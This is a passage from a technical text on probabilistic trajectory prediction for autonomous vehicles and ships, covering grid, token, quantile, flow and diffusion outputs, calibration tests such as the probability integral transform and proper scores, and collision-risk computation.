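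The amount of data also limits how well the mixture can represent rare manoeuvres. In example B, almost all of the collision risk comes from the cut-in component, so a given percentage error in its weight causes nearly the same percentage error in the risk. With 1,000 similar scenes, a weight of 1% is estimated from about ten recordings and has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, or nearly a third of its value. If the data contain no recordings of a manoeuvre, training will not produce a component for it, however large $K$ is. The designer can reserve a component for that manoeuvre and set its weight by hand from crash reports or other evidence.

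Average NLL on new data helps the designer choose between three and five components for common manoeuvres. It is much less useful for rare ones, which barely affect the average. The designer should collect recordings of each rare manoeuvre and check whether any component gives it a reasonable probability before it happens.

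## Predicting without a fixed formula

A Gaussian mixture can have as many peaks as components, but each component is still a Gaussian. Other networks output a distribution with no set formula, or a set of sample paths without a density. Their designers still choose settings in advance, such as the size of a grid cell or the number of sampling steps, and those choices limit the risks a planner can compute.

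### Grids

A grid predictor divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a number for every future time step. In a *histogram*, the number is the probability that one agent's centre will be in that cell. The probabilities at each time step add up to one, and the loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the cell the agent reached.

In an *occupancy grid*, the number is the probability that anything at all will cover the cell. *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (2016) estimated such grids with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In a recent network, *V2X-WAM* (2026), each cell has its own sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. The usual loss for one cell is

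$$-o\log p-(1-o)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if something covered the cell and 0 if not. The average loss is lowest when $p$ equals the share of similar scenes in which the cell was occupied. Nothing in this requires one peak or a particular tail, so a grid can show the cyclist of example A on both sides of the obstacle and almost nowhere in between.

The designer still fixes the cell size and the time step. *OccWAM* (2026) predicts a 64 m square around the car in 1 m cells, in six frames half a second apart. These 24,576 cells are too coarse to distinguish a pass with 20 cm to spare from one with 80 cm. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between frames. The network also compresses each frame to an 8 × 8 array of learned codes, one for every 8 m square, so its effective resolution may be coarser than 1 m.

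An occupancy grid also omits how the cells depend on one another. Suppose the machine's planned position covers ten cells, each with a 5% probability of being occupied. For this same grid, the collision probability is 5% if the ten cells can only be occupied together, 40% if they are independent, and 50% if no two can be occupied at once.

Many recent networks also predict a velocity for each cell. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) moves occupied cells along these velocities from one frame to the next. *V2X-WAM* combines this with a direct prediction, which can include objects that were not there before. In the *UniOcc* benchmark (2025), motion information improved three-second forecasts on nuScenes and Waymo data. However, the benchmark measures the overlap between predicted and actual cells, so it doesn't test whether cells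 given a 1% chance of being occupied are occupied 1% of the time.

### Motion tokens

A token predictor treats movement like text. The designer defines a vocabulary of small movements or positions, and the network gives each one a probability, draws one, adds it to the history and repeats. The probability of a whole path is the product

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},x),$$

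where $x$ is the observed scene and $a_t$ is the token at step $t$. Training minimises the negative log of the probability given to each token that actually came next. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, so a path that has begun to turn left tends to continue left, and the average of a left and a right turn need not appear.

A movement outside the vocabulary has zero probability, however. If the hardest braking token is 6 m/s², the forecast cannot include an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Small errors also multiply along a path. If the network overstates the probability of each of ten tokens by 10%, it overstates the path's probability by a factor of 2.6.

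Running time grows with the number of tokens. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) tested three kinds of output in the same system, though it plans the car's own path rather than predicting other agents' paths. The token version took 95 ms for paths averaging 5.6 tokens and 170 ms for paths averaging 17.8. A flow-matching version with ten steps took about 145 ms regardless of path length, and a version that produced the whole path in one pass took 74 ms. A predictor has to cover every nearby agent, so the relevant running time is for a large batch of agents, as *SHARP* (2026) points out.

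### TrAISformer and later ship predictors

Large ships broadcast their position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *TrAISformer* (Nguyen and Fablet, 2021) used these messages to forecast ships' positions hours ahead in Danish waters. It divides latitude and longitude into bins of 0.01°, speed into bins of 1 knot and course into bins of 5°. A transformer outputs a probability for every bin, draws one bin for each of the four quantities, and repeats this for each ten-minute step of the forecast.

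The reason for using bins was the same as in example A. When half the ships turn left and half turn right, a model trained with a squared-error loss predicts a route between the two. With bins, the average error one hour ahead was 0.9 km, compared with 10.2 km for the same architecture trained on squared error. This comparison favors the bins because the 0.9 km comes from the best of 16 sampled routes, chosen after the fact. When TrAISformer output only the most likely bin at each step, its error was 2.4 km, still less than a quarter of the squared-error figure.

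This method does not directly give a joint distribution over position, because latitude and longitude have separate outputs. Suppose a ship will be either to the north-west or to the south-east at the next step, with equal probability. Each output correctly assigns 50% to each of its two options, but sampling them separately puts a quarter of the samples in each of the four corners, so half of the samples are in the north-east or south-west, where the ship will not go.

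*Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) retested TrAISformer on newer data from Denmark and the US Gulf Coast, with no ship in both the training and test sets. Following the most likely bins gave errors 2.1 to 3.2 times as large as choosing the best of 16 samples. A forecast of constant speed and course with random noise added gained about three fifths as much from choosing the best of 16, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the published accuracy therefore came from this way of scoring, although TrAISformer still beat constant velocity without it.

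The vocabulary mattered more when Raisi and Nazarzehi Had withheld part of the sea from training. TrAISformer's bins are fixed places on the map, and in unfamiliar waters its error was five to eight times that of a constant-velocity prediction. With bins for the offset from the ship's last position, the error was at most 1.2 times the constant-velocity error. They also report that the released sampler draws only from the ten most likely bins, so it never draws the eleventh, which can have a probability of up to 9%.

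Later ship predictors have kept the classes. *AIS Data-Driven Maritime Monitoring Based on Transformer* (2025), a review, lists versions for inland and fishing vessels. Another variant, AISFormer, changes how the transformer weighs past time steps, but Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's reconstruction of it was no more accurate than TrAISformer. They also trained a small LSTM to output displacements directly. Its error was within 10% of the error of TrAISformer's most likely route in Denmark and slightly lower in the United States, so the classes are useful for representing several possible routes rather than for making a single route more accurate.

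These predictions are not precise enough for two ships about to meet. At Danish latitudes, a bin is 1.1 km by 0.6 km, and converting a true position to bins and back introduces an average error of 0.32 km. Nguyen and Fablet consider such an error negligible for search and rescue or port planning, the uses they designed the method for.

### Quantiles

A quantile network outputs boundaries. For a chosen share $q$, it learns the value $\hat y$ that a share $q$ of outcomes will fall below, using the loss

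$$\max\big(q(y-\hat y),\,(q-1)(y-\hat y)\big).$$

With $q=0.975$, an outcome 1 m above the predicted boundary $\hat y$ has a loss of 0.975, and an outcome 1 m below it has a loss of 0.025. The derivative of the average loss is $F(\hat y)-q$, where $F(\hat y)$ is the true share of outcomes below $\hat y$. The average loss is therefore lowest when 97.5% of outcomes fall below $\hat y$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

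Schöller (2026), in *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data*, trained transformers this way to forecast ships ten minutes ahead, predicting the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles of each coordinate. The interval between the outer two quantiles should contain 95% of outcomes. It contained 95 to 96% in waters covered by the training data and 82 to 83% in unfamiliar waters. A forecast took 6 to 7 ms, compared with 157 ms for an earlier network that had to draw many samples.

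Predicting paths more accurately did not improve the intervals. When Schöller trained the networks on the previously unfamiliar area, the average position error fell from about 0.30 km to 0.21 km, but the intervals' coverage also fell, to between 71 and 75%.

The designer chooses the shares, and the network's output does not show how probability is spread between or beyond them. In example A, the 95% interval runs from 2.5 m on the left to 2.5 m on the right and includes the safe place behind the obstacle. Separate intervals for each axis are also easy to misread. Schöller draws them as ellipses labelled 95%, but if the two coordinates were independent Gaussians, such an ellipse would contain only 85% of outcomes. Estimating quantiles for very small risks requires data from the tails, and the scarcity of such data also limited Cheng and colleagues' motorway tubes.

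### Normalizing flows

A *normalizing flow* starts with Gaussian noise $\mathbf z$ and transforms it into a position $\mathbf y=f(\mathbf z)$ with a function that the computer can also run backwards. The density is then explicit:

$$p(\mathbf y)=\mathcal N(\mathbf z;0,I)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial\mathbf z}{\partial\mathbf y}\right|,\qquad \mathbf z=f^{-1}(\mathbf y).$$

The determinant accounts for how much the function squeezes or stretches space. Training uses the NLL, as for a Gaussian, but the predicted distribution can be skewed or curved, or have several peaks.

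The remaining assumption is that $f$ is continuous and reversible. It can stretch the noise but not split it, so there is always some probability between two modes. In example A, suppose the network can stretch one unit of noise to at most 20 m. The metre in which the robot would be hit then corresponds to at least 0.05 units of noise near the middle of the bell curve, which has a probability of about 2%. This is much closer to the true figure than the single Gaussian's 19.5%, but the true figure is 3 in 10 million, and matching it would require a stretch of more than a million metres per unit. Any such limit also makes the far tail fall off at least as fast as that of some Gaussian, though possibly a very wide one.

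### Diffusion and flow matching

*Diffusion* models learn to remove noise. During training, the software takes a recorded path $s_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$s_j=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_j}\,s_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_j}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_j$ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero as the step number $j$ rises. The network sees $s_j$ and the scene and estimates $\epsilon$, with squared error as the loss. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Each step is Gaussian, but many in a row can lead to several separate groups of paths.

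Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use such a model to generate the movements of other agents under changed conditions, such as denser traffic. They enlarge the planner's safety regions to allow for the difference between the generated and real distributions of paths. Their simulations show that this correction is needed even when the generated data are close to the real data.

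*Flow matching* replaces the many noisy steps with a smoother route from noise to a predicted path. The method draws a straight line from noise $Y^0$ to a recorded path $Y^1$, picks a point $Y^t=(1-t)Y^0+tY^1$ on it, and trains the network to estimate the direction $Y^1-Y^0$ from that point, again using squared error as the loss. To make a forecast, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the estimated directions in small steps.

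Training with squared error normally makes a network predict the average of the modes, but here taking enough sampling steps prevents this. At each point, the network learns the average direction over all the futures whose paths could pass through that point. Near the start, this includes every future, and later only those on one side. A single-step sampler uses only the first average, so in example A even a perfectly trained network would send every sample to 0 m, directly behind the obstacle. With two steps and noise of 1 m, the samples separate, but about 12% still land within half a metre of the centre.

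*TrajFlow* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses one step, and five or ten steps did no better. One step is enough because of a changed objective, which has the network output 64 paths at once and trains it on only the path nearest to the recording. The variety therefore probably comes more from this winner-takes-all training than from the noise. A filter then reduces the 64 paths to six. On Waymo's data, the best of the six was on average 0.571 m from the true path over eight seconds, compared with 0.605 m for MTR, a predictor with a Gaussian-mixture output, and 0.572 m for EDA, the closest competitor on this measure. The regression loss keeps a Gaussian-mixture form for stable training. Each path's confidence score comes from a separate sigmoid, so the scores need not add up to one.

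In *FloCOS*, Dong, Zhan and colleagues (2026) apply flow matching to regions instead of paths. Their network takes one second of traffic as input and generates eight moving polygons, whose union should contain the whole body of another car for the next two seconds. The training loss adds two penalties to the flow-matching loss, one for any part of the car left outside the union and one for the union's area. They tested the network in 1,000 Waymo scenes and gave its forecasts to a planner. An interaction counted as completed if the planner's car got through without colliding, leaving the road or failing to find a path.

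| Output | Car fully covered for 2 s | Predicted area ÷ car's area | Interactions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloCOS | 99.3% | 3.10 | 85.6% |
| FloCOS, penalty on each polygon's area | 26.0% | 4.62 | 57.2% |
| Flow matching of centre paths, with a margin | 66.1% | 3.84 | 9.6% |
| Gaussian output for the polygons | 13.4% | 2.99 | 61.1% |
| MTR's Gaussian mixture, converted to regions | 69.7% | 2.18 | 85.2% |

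The table is weaker evidence against the Gaussian than it first appears. The Gaussian in the fourth row has no correlations and describes the polygons' coefficients, so it is a much cruder output than a Gaussian for position. Coverage falls almost as far in the second row, which keeps flow matching and changes only the area penalty, so most of the 99.3% seems to come from training directly for coverage. The mixture in the last row completed nearly as many interactions, even though its smaller regions missed the car far more often. The other cars replayed their recorded paths and did not react, so completion is a limited measure of safety.

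### Estimating a small risk from samples

A planner with sample paths estimates the collision probability $p$ by counting the share that hit it. With $N$ independent samples, the standard error of that share, relative to $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million samples. Being within 10% with 95% confidence takes 3.8 million. A risk of 10⁻⁸ needs ten billion samples for the same relative standard error. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99.4% chance that 64 independent samples contain no collision. By the rule of three, a count of zero then shows only, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about 5%.

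Computing power is part of the problem. Dong and colleagues count 12.9 billion arithmetic operations for one TrajFlow forecast, about the same as for MTR. A million separate runs for one agent would take two minutes on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second. FloCOS takes 0.032 billion operations, so a million runs of a network that small would take a third of a second. But FloCOS uses the same eight noise inputs every time instead of drawing fresh samples, so its output is repeatable but can't be used to estimate probabilities by counting outcomes.

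Engineers can use fewer samples by drawing a larger share of them from the dangerous region and giving each of those a lower weight, a method called *importance sampling*. This requires the probability density, which a normalizing flow provides. Yan and colleagues note that diffusion models need a lot of computation to calculate it.

Drawing more samples only makes the estimate of risk under the generator's distribution more precise. If training left the cut-in of example B with half its real probability, a million samples would give a precise estimate that is half the real risk. If the generator never produces the cut-in, the count stays at zero however many samples are drawn.

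Flexible outputs also need more data to estimate small probabilities accurately. A Gaussian for one position has five parameters, all of which every recording helps to estimate, while a 64 × 64 histogram has 4,096 cells. If a cell's true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 recordings of similar scenes will fall in it. Networks reduce this problem by sharing information between cells and scenes, but the estimated probability of a rare event then depends on how the network generalises rather than on how often the event was observed.

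### When a formula is still worth keeping

The best evidence for predicting without a fixed formula comes from settings with clearly separate routes and plenty of data, such as the shipping lanes in TrAISformer. In Makansi and colleagues' comparison on real campus footage, a free-form histogram also beat the standard mixture network with Laplace components.

On their simulated crossing, the result was the reverse. Makansi and colleagues conclude that parametric outputs are superior, but they had generated the simulated data from Gaussians and given the networks 20,000 examples, so a Gaussian mixture already belonged to the right family. The result shows how much a correct formula helps when data are limited, but it is little evidence about behaviour that does not follow the formula.

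A fixed formula has less of a speed advantage than it used to. One pass is still faster than ten (74 ms against 145 ms in *DriveVLA-W0*), but TrajFlow needs only one step and FloCOS is far smaller than MTR. The explicit density is a more lasting advantage because it lets the planner compute a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a mixture in one calculation, although the result is only as accurate as the assumed tail.

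A mixture is also easier to inspect and correct than a sample generator. If a mixture gives a cut-in a weight of 0.2%, an engineer can read that weight and change it by hand. If a sample generator gives the cut-in the same probability, the engineer needs about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and has to retrain the network or reweight its samples to correct the probability.

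## Testing whether the predicted distribution fits

Every kind of output, whether a Gaussian, a mixture or a set of samples, needs testing on recordings the network did not see in training. Each real scene happens only once, so the tests must work with a single observed outcome per scene.

### One outcome per scene

If a network gives a left turn a 30% chance and the car turns left, that single outcome cannot show whether 30% was right. Recorded traffic hardly ever repeats exactly the same input, which is why Makansi and colleagues needed their simulated crossing. The ForkingPath dataset, described in *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction*, also supplies several true futures for each agent.

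With ordinary recordings, the engineer has to pool outcomes from many scenes. Each scene has a different forecast, so the engineer first puts the outcomes on a common scale, for example by recording whether each one fell inside the 90% region predicted for its scene. If the forecasts are right, about 90% of the outcomes will fall inside, even if the distribution differs in every scene.

Such tests assume that the scenes are independent. A car filmed for ten seconds at ten frames per second gives a hundred nearly identical forecasts, which provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models that generate video of the road ahead, therefore uses at most one scene from each recorded drive.

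### What displacement errors leave out

Most benchmarks score a forecast by its distance from the real path. The average displacement error is the mean distance over the path, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last step. Neither uses the predicted spread. In example A, where the cyclist passes 2 m to the left or right, a forecast of 0 m has an average error of 2.00 m and a forecast of +2 m has one of 2.12 m, so the forecast of 0 m scores better even though the cyclist never passes there. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) cites a similar earlier finding that scoring only the most probable path favours predictors with a single path.

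A better distribution may not improve the distance score. *Cyclist Intention Detection* (2021) reports mixture forecasts that were sharper and more reliable than those of an earlier method but had similar positional accuracy.

Researchers usually score predictors that output several paths by *best-of-N*, which counts only the predicted path closest to the real one. *FlowATC* (2026), on aircraft trajectories, argues that this score rewards one good sample and ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. For the cyclist, two paths at −2 m and +2 m get the same score whether the network weights them 50:50 or 99:1.

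*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* shows that such scores depend heavily on how the reported paths are chosen from the predicted distribution. It trained one network and used two methods to choose six paths from the same distribution for Waymo's benchmark. Paths chosen to minimize distance error had a best-of-six final error of 1.03 m and a *soft mAP* of 0.16. Soft mAP rewards confident paths that end inside a window around the true endpoint, and higher is better. Paths chosen to end inside that window had an error of 1.33 m and a soft mAP of 0.50.

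### Coverage at several levels

The simplest test of a distribution is to count how many outcomes fall inside a predicted interval. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes this test for a one-dimensional forecast. For a level such as 90%, the engineer finds the interval that leaves 5% of the predicted probability on each side, counts the outcomes inside it and compares the count with a binomial distribution. If the forecast is correct, between 84 and 95 outcomes out of 100 usually fall inside the interval.

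One level is not enough, as the fitted Gaussians for the cyclist and for the car that rarely cuts in (example B) demonstrate.

| Distance from the mean | Expected inside | Cyclist (A) | Car that rarely cuts in (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38.3% | 0.05% | 54.8% |
| 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 53.0% | 86.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

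Checking only the two-standard-deviation interval would make both forecasts look safely cautious. The cyclist forecast's error shows up in the narrower intervals, which contain too few outcomes because almost no cyclists pass through the middle. The only sign that the car forecast is overconfident is in the last row, where 1% of outcomes fall outside the interval instead of the predicted 0.3%.

### The probability integral transform

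The *probability integral transform* checks all levels together. For each scene, the engineer computes

$$U=F(y),$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the predicted probability that lies below the outcome $y$. If the forecasts are right, $U$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so a histogram of $U$ over many scenes is flat. A U-shaped histogram usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle that they are too wide, and a slope that they lean to one side.

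The cyclist's histogram has none of these shapes. About 41% of the outcomes fall in the second tenth and 41% in the ninth, with 8% in each of the third and eighth, 1% in each of the first and last, and almost none in the middle four. The car's histogram is harder to read. Its last tenth contains all the dangerous outcomes, the cut-ins, but holds only 2.9% of outcomes instead of 10%, because the Gaussian is too wide for ordinary lane keeping.

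The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* measures the largest gap between the share of scenes with $U$ below some value and that value. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, it rejects the forecasts if the gap exceeds 0.136 with 100 scenes or 0.071 with 365. The cyclist's gap is about 0.25, so 100 similar scenes are more than enough to detect it.

Valentin argues that a safety test should reject only overconfidence, and therefore folds the transform into $V=|2U-1|$, which measures how far out an outcome lies but not on which side. The folded version reacts only weakly to a biased mean. If the mean is off by half a standard deviation, the gap is 0.20 before folding and 0.06 after. Valentin regards this as desirable where a realistic spread matters more than the mean. The folded version is a poor choice for collision avoidance, because a robot that passes three standard deviations from the predicted mean,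 on the side where the true mean lies, would face 4.6 times the computed risk under this bias.

Testing a predictor that outputs samples does not require a formula for $F$. The engineer can rank the real outcome among the $K$ samples. If the samples come from the right distribution, every rank is equally likely, so the outcome falls below or above all of them with probability $2/(K+1)$, or 11.8% for 16 samples. Testing a two-sided tail of 0.1% this way takes 1,999 samples per scene.

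### Positions on the ground

Points on the ground have no natural order, so the transform cannot be applied to them directly. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) notes that no general uniformity result exists in several dimensions. For a Gaussian forecast, the engineer can compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2$ from the predicted mean to each outcome and compare these values with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the forecast is correct, a share $\exp(-d^2/2)$ of outcomes lies more than $d$ standard deviations from the mean, so 39% fall within one standard deviation, 86% within two and 99% within three. The usual 68%, 95% and 99.7% apply only in one dimension, and an engineer who uses them here will wrongly conclude that a perfect predictor is overconfident. The value $1-\exp(-d^2/2)$ is uniform for a correct Gaussian,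 so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test applies to it as before.

Averaging $d^2$ does not test whether the errors are Gaussian, because the best-fitting Gaussian has the right covariance, which makes the average exactly 2 whatever the shape of the true distribution. The distance also discards direction, so the engineer should apply the one-dimensional transform separately to the errors along and across the agent's heading.

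*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies such coverage checks to the raw forecast, before a conformal correction resizes its regions using past errors. This order is sensible because a correction can bring the 95% region to 95% coverage while leaving coverage wrong at every other level.

### Highest-density regions for mixtures

Like the quantile intervals, a central interval includes the gap between two modes. If the network predicts the cyclist's true distribution, the central 50% interval runs from −2 m to +2 m. The *highest-density region* is the smallest set with the required probability. At 50%, it consists of two strips, each about 0.4 m wide, around −2 m and +2 m. For a symmetric distribution, the central interval and the highest-density region coincide only if there is a single peak. Valentin, who prefers central intervals, says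 they coincide for symmetric distributions but leaves out this condition.

To test a mixture, the engineer draws perhaps 1,000 samples from it and computes the predicted density at each sample and at the real outcome. The share of samples with a higher density than the outcome estimates the probability contained in the smallest highest-density region that reaches the outcome. If the mixture fits, these shares should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over many scenes.

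This test can miss wrong weights. If the network gives each side 50% but every cyclist passes on the left, the network still passes the test because the predicted density is the same on both sides. The engineer should check the weights directly by collecting the modes that received a probability of, for example, 20 to 30% and counting how often the agent followed them. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* included such a check in 2018, counting a mode as followed if it was the best match to the real path.

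### Proper scores

A predictor can pass these tests even when its forecasts are too vague to be useful. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) makes this point and recommends proper scoring rules. These scores, which include the NLL, are lowest on average for the true distribution and also reward *sharpness*, meaning concentrated forecasts.

Herman and colleagues find scores such as the NLL hard to interpret, and the NLL's value even depends on the units: measuring in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 for each coordinate. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is in metres:

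$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term on the right rewards closeness to the outcome, and the second stops the forecast from shrinking to a single point. The *energy score* replaces the absolute differences with distances between positions or whole paths. Shahroudi and Kull recommend it in *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score* because they consider the evaluation of trajectory predictors primitive compared with the predictors' outputs. *Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* (2022) reports both the energy score and the coverage of a 90% region.

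| Average score (lower is better) | Fitted Gaussian | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist (A), NLL | 2.12 | 0.91 |
| Cyclist (A), CRPS | 1.21 m | 1.08 m |
| Car that rarely cuts in (B), NLL | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Car that rarely cuts in (B), CRPS | 0.210 m | 0.201 m |

Both scores rank the true distribution first, but for the car the CRPS differs by only 9 mm, even though the Gaussian misses almost all of the collision risk. Neither score has a fixed threshold for an acceptable fit. Liu and colleagues split the expected CRPS into the unavoidable uncertainty of the outcome and the forecast's distance from the true distribution, but only the sum can be estimated from real recordings. Proper scores are therefore useful for choosing between two predictors on the same scenes, but much less useful for deciding whether either is safe.

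Computing an NLL for a sample-based predictor requires an extra step. *FlowATC* places a Gaussian on each sample, with a width set by a standard rule, evaluates the sum, and describes the resulting NLL as approximate. This can smooth the forecast considerably. With 20 samples of the cyclist, the one-dimensional version of the rule gives each Gaussian a standard deviation of 1.1 m, so the smoothed forecast puts about 8% of its probability within half a metre of the centre, where the cyclist almost never goes. The CRPS and energy score avoid this smoothing because they use the samples directly.

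### Errors that cancel

Pooling test cases can hide large errors of opposite sign. For example, a predictor's one-dimensional Gaussians might be twice the correct width for cars going straight and half the correct width for cars about to turn, in a test set with equal numbers of both.

| Scenes | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight | 95.4% | 100.0% |
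| About to turn | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| Pooled | 66.9% | 84.1% |
| Expected | 68.3% | 95.4% |

At one standard deviation, the pooled figure looks almost perfect. The second column reveals a problem but not which scenes cause it.

Pooled tests cannot detect some poor forecasts. Suppose a parked van blocks one side of the cyclist's path in every scene, left and right equally often, and the cyclist always takes the open side. A network that doesn't use the van's position and always gives each side a 50% probability passes the coverage test, the transform and the highest-density test at every level, even with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a forecast passes every pooled rank test if it always gives the overall distribution of outcomes, regardless of the scene. A proper score can reveal the problem, because a network that takes account of the van scores better.

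The direct remedy is to split the scenes and repeat the tests in each group. Useful groups for collision avoidance are:

- the manoeuvre, such as a car in a turning lane or one with its indicator on
- the agent's speed
- its distance from the machine's planned path
- the width of the forecast itself, which Valentin recommends dividing into three to ten groups, since a predictor may be overconfident exactly where it reports little uncertainty.

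The engineer has to group scenes by what was known when the network made its forecast. If they are grouped by what the agent did afterwards, even a perfect predictor fails the test. In example B, the true probability of a cut-in is 1%, so in a group containing only scenes where the car cut in, every outcome lies in the least likely part of the forecast.

Splitting the scenes into groups also increases the number of tests. Three manoeuvres, three speeds and three distances make 27 groups, and at a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a perfect predictor has a 75% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the 5% by 27, which gives about 0.2% per test, brings the overall rate back to 5%, but each test then needs more scenes to detect a real fault.

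### How many scenes a tail check needs

A tail test counts the outcomes outside a region that should contain all but a share δ of them. The number of scenes required depends on the size of the error the test must detect. The figures below assume independent scenes, a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast and a 95% chance of detecting a wrong one.

| Stated share outside, δ | Scenes to detect twice the stated share | Scenes to detect ten times the stated share |
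|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 63 |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 630 |
| 0.0001 | 160,000 | 6,300 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 billion | 63 million |

These numbers apply to each group separately. They are larger than those the rule of three gives because that rule applies only to tests with no failures.

Testing the tail directly takes far fewer scenes than testing the whole distribution. In example B, the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is only 0.01 and would take about 15,000 scenes to exceed the rejection limit. But 300 scenes have a 95% chance of including at least one cut-in, which lies more than five standard deviations out. If the Gaussian were right, the chance of seeing at least one such outcome in 300 scenes would be about 1 in 6,000.

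Large test sets cause the opposite problem, because they lead to the rejection of every approximate model, however small its error. Valentin therefore proposes a tolerance, typically 0.01 to 0.05, by which the coverage may fall short of the stated level. This is far too large in the tail. With a tolerance of 0.01, a region with a stated risk of 0.1% could miss 1.1% of outcomes, and the Gaussian in example B would always pass. For collision risk, the tolerance should instead be a ratio, such as at most twice the stated share of outcomes outside the region.

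### Audits of published predictors

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that calibration has received much less attention in motion prediction than uncertainty estimation in general, and that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new or interactive ones, a pattern that pooled tests hide.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, who also turn the chi-squared comparison into a training loss, measured the coverage of published Gaussian predictors on small pedestrian datasets. Their published deviations correspond to these shares:

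| Predictor and scene | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 39% | 86% | 99% |
| Social LSTM, UNIV | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| Social LSTM, ZARA | 67% | 88% | 95% |
| DSTIGCN, UNIV | 35% | 62% | 79% |
| DSTIGCN, ETH | 32% | 50% | 62% |

The distributions predicted by DSTIGCN, a 2025 network, are clearly too narrow. On the ETH scene, it had the smallest average displacement error of the four architectures (1.14 m, compared with 2.26 m for Social LSTM), but 38% of pedestrians ended up outside a region that should contain about 99% of them. Choosing the architecture with the smallest error would therefore have selected the one with the least reliable regions. Overfitting may be partly responsible, since the ETH training set is very small.

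Too many outcomes fall near the centre of Social LSTM's predicted distribution, and too many fall far from it. On UNIV, about three times the expected share fall beyond three standard deviations. Heavy tails can produce this pattern, but so can a mixture of forecasts that are too wide in some scenes and too narrow in others. The pooled figures do not show which explanation is correct.

On Waymo's much larger driving dataset, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* offers an indirect test. Its method selects the six endpoints that would give the lowest best-of-six error if the network's predicted distribution were true. If the distribution is good, choosing these endpoints should also reduce the real error. For MTR, which outputs a mixture of 64 Gaussians, the error fell from 1.24 m to 1.06 m. For one version of QCNet, which outputs Laplace distributions, it rose from 1.34 m to 2.96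 m. The authors attribute this rise to the Laplace axes, which are aligned with the car's last observed heading and are therefore misaligned on bends. The network compensates with wider, rounder distributions, which spread out the selected endpoints. This is good evidence that QCNet's distribution has the wrong shape, but MTR's improvement does not prove that its predicted probabilities are right, least of all in the tails.

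In the most careful of these audits, Liu and colleagues tested a different kind of predictor, using eleven video models and 200 scenes from Argoverse 2. They fixed the main analysis before measuring any test scene. Each model generated 16 futures per scene, and the same software measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead in both the generated and real videos. The real outcome fell outside the range of all 16 futures in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst, compared with the 11.8% expected if the predicted distribution were correct. With only two futures per scene, the excess over the expected rate was only 11 to 32%, so testing with so few samples would have hidden most of the problem.

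None of these models assumes a Gaussian for the position of the car ahead, so avoiding that assumption does not by itself make the predicted probabilities accurate. The errors also differed between models and scene types. Two models placed the car ahead too far away, which is the dangerous direction, and three placed it too close. Five models missed the camera car's travel distance in at least 70% of scenes, but four of them missed the position of oncoming vehicles in no more than a third. Sixteen samples and 200 scenes are enough to establish errors this large, but too few to test a risk of 1 in 1,000.

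## Computing collision risk over a whole path

For each candidate path, the planner needs the probability of a collision at any time before the path ends. It usually computes the risk at each time step and then combines these risks. Both calculations involve assumptions, so the path's risk can be wrong even if the predicted distribution is right at every step.

### Risk at one moment

Two round bodies touch when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii. More generally, let $S$ be the set of relative positions at which the machine and the agent overlap. The collision probability at step $t$ is then

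$$P_t=\int_S p_t(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x},$$

where $p_t$ is the density of the agent's position relative to the machine. For a mixture, the planner computes this integral for each component and adds the results, weighted by the component weights.

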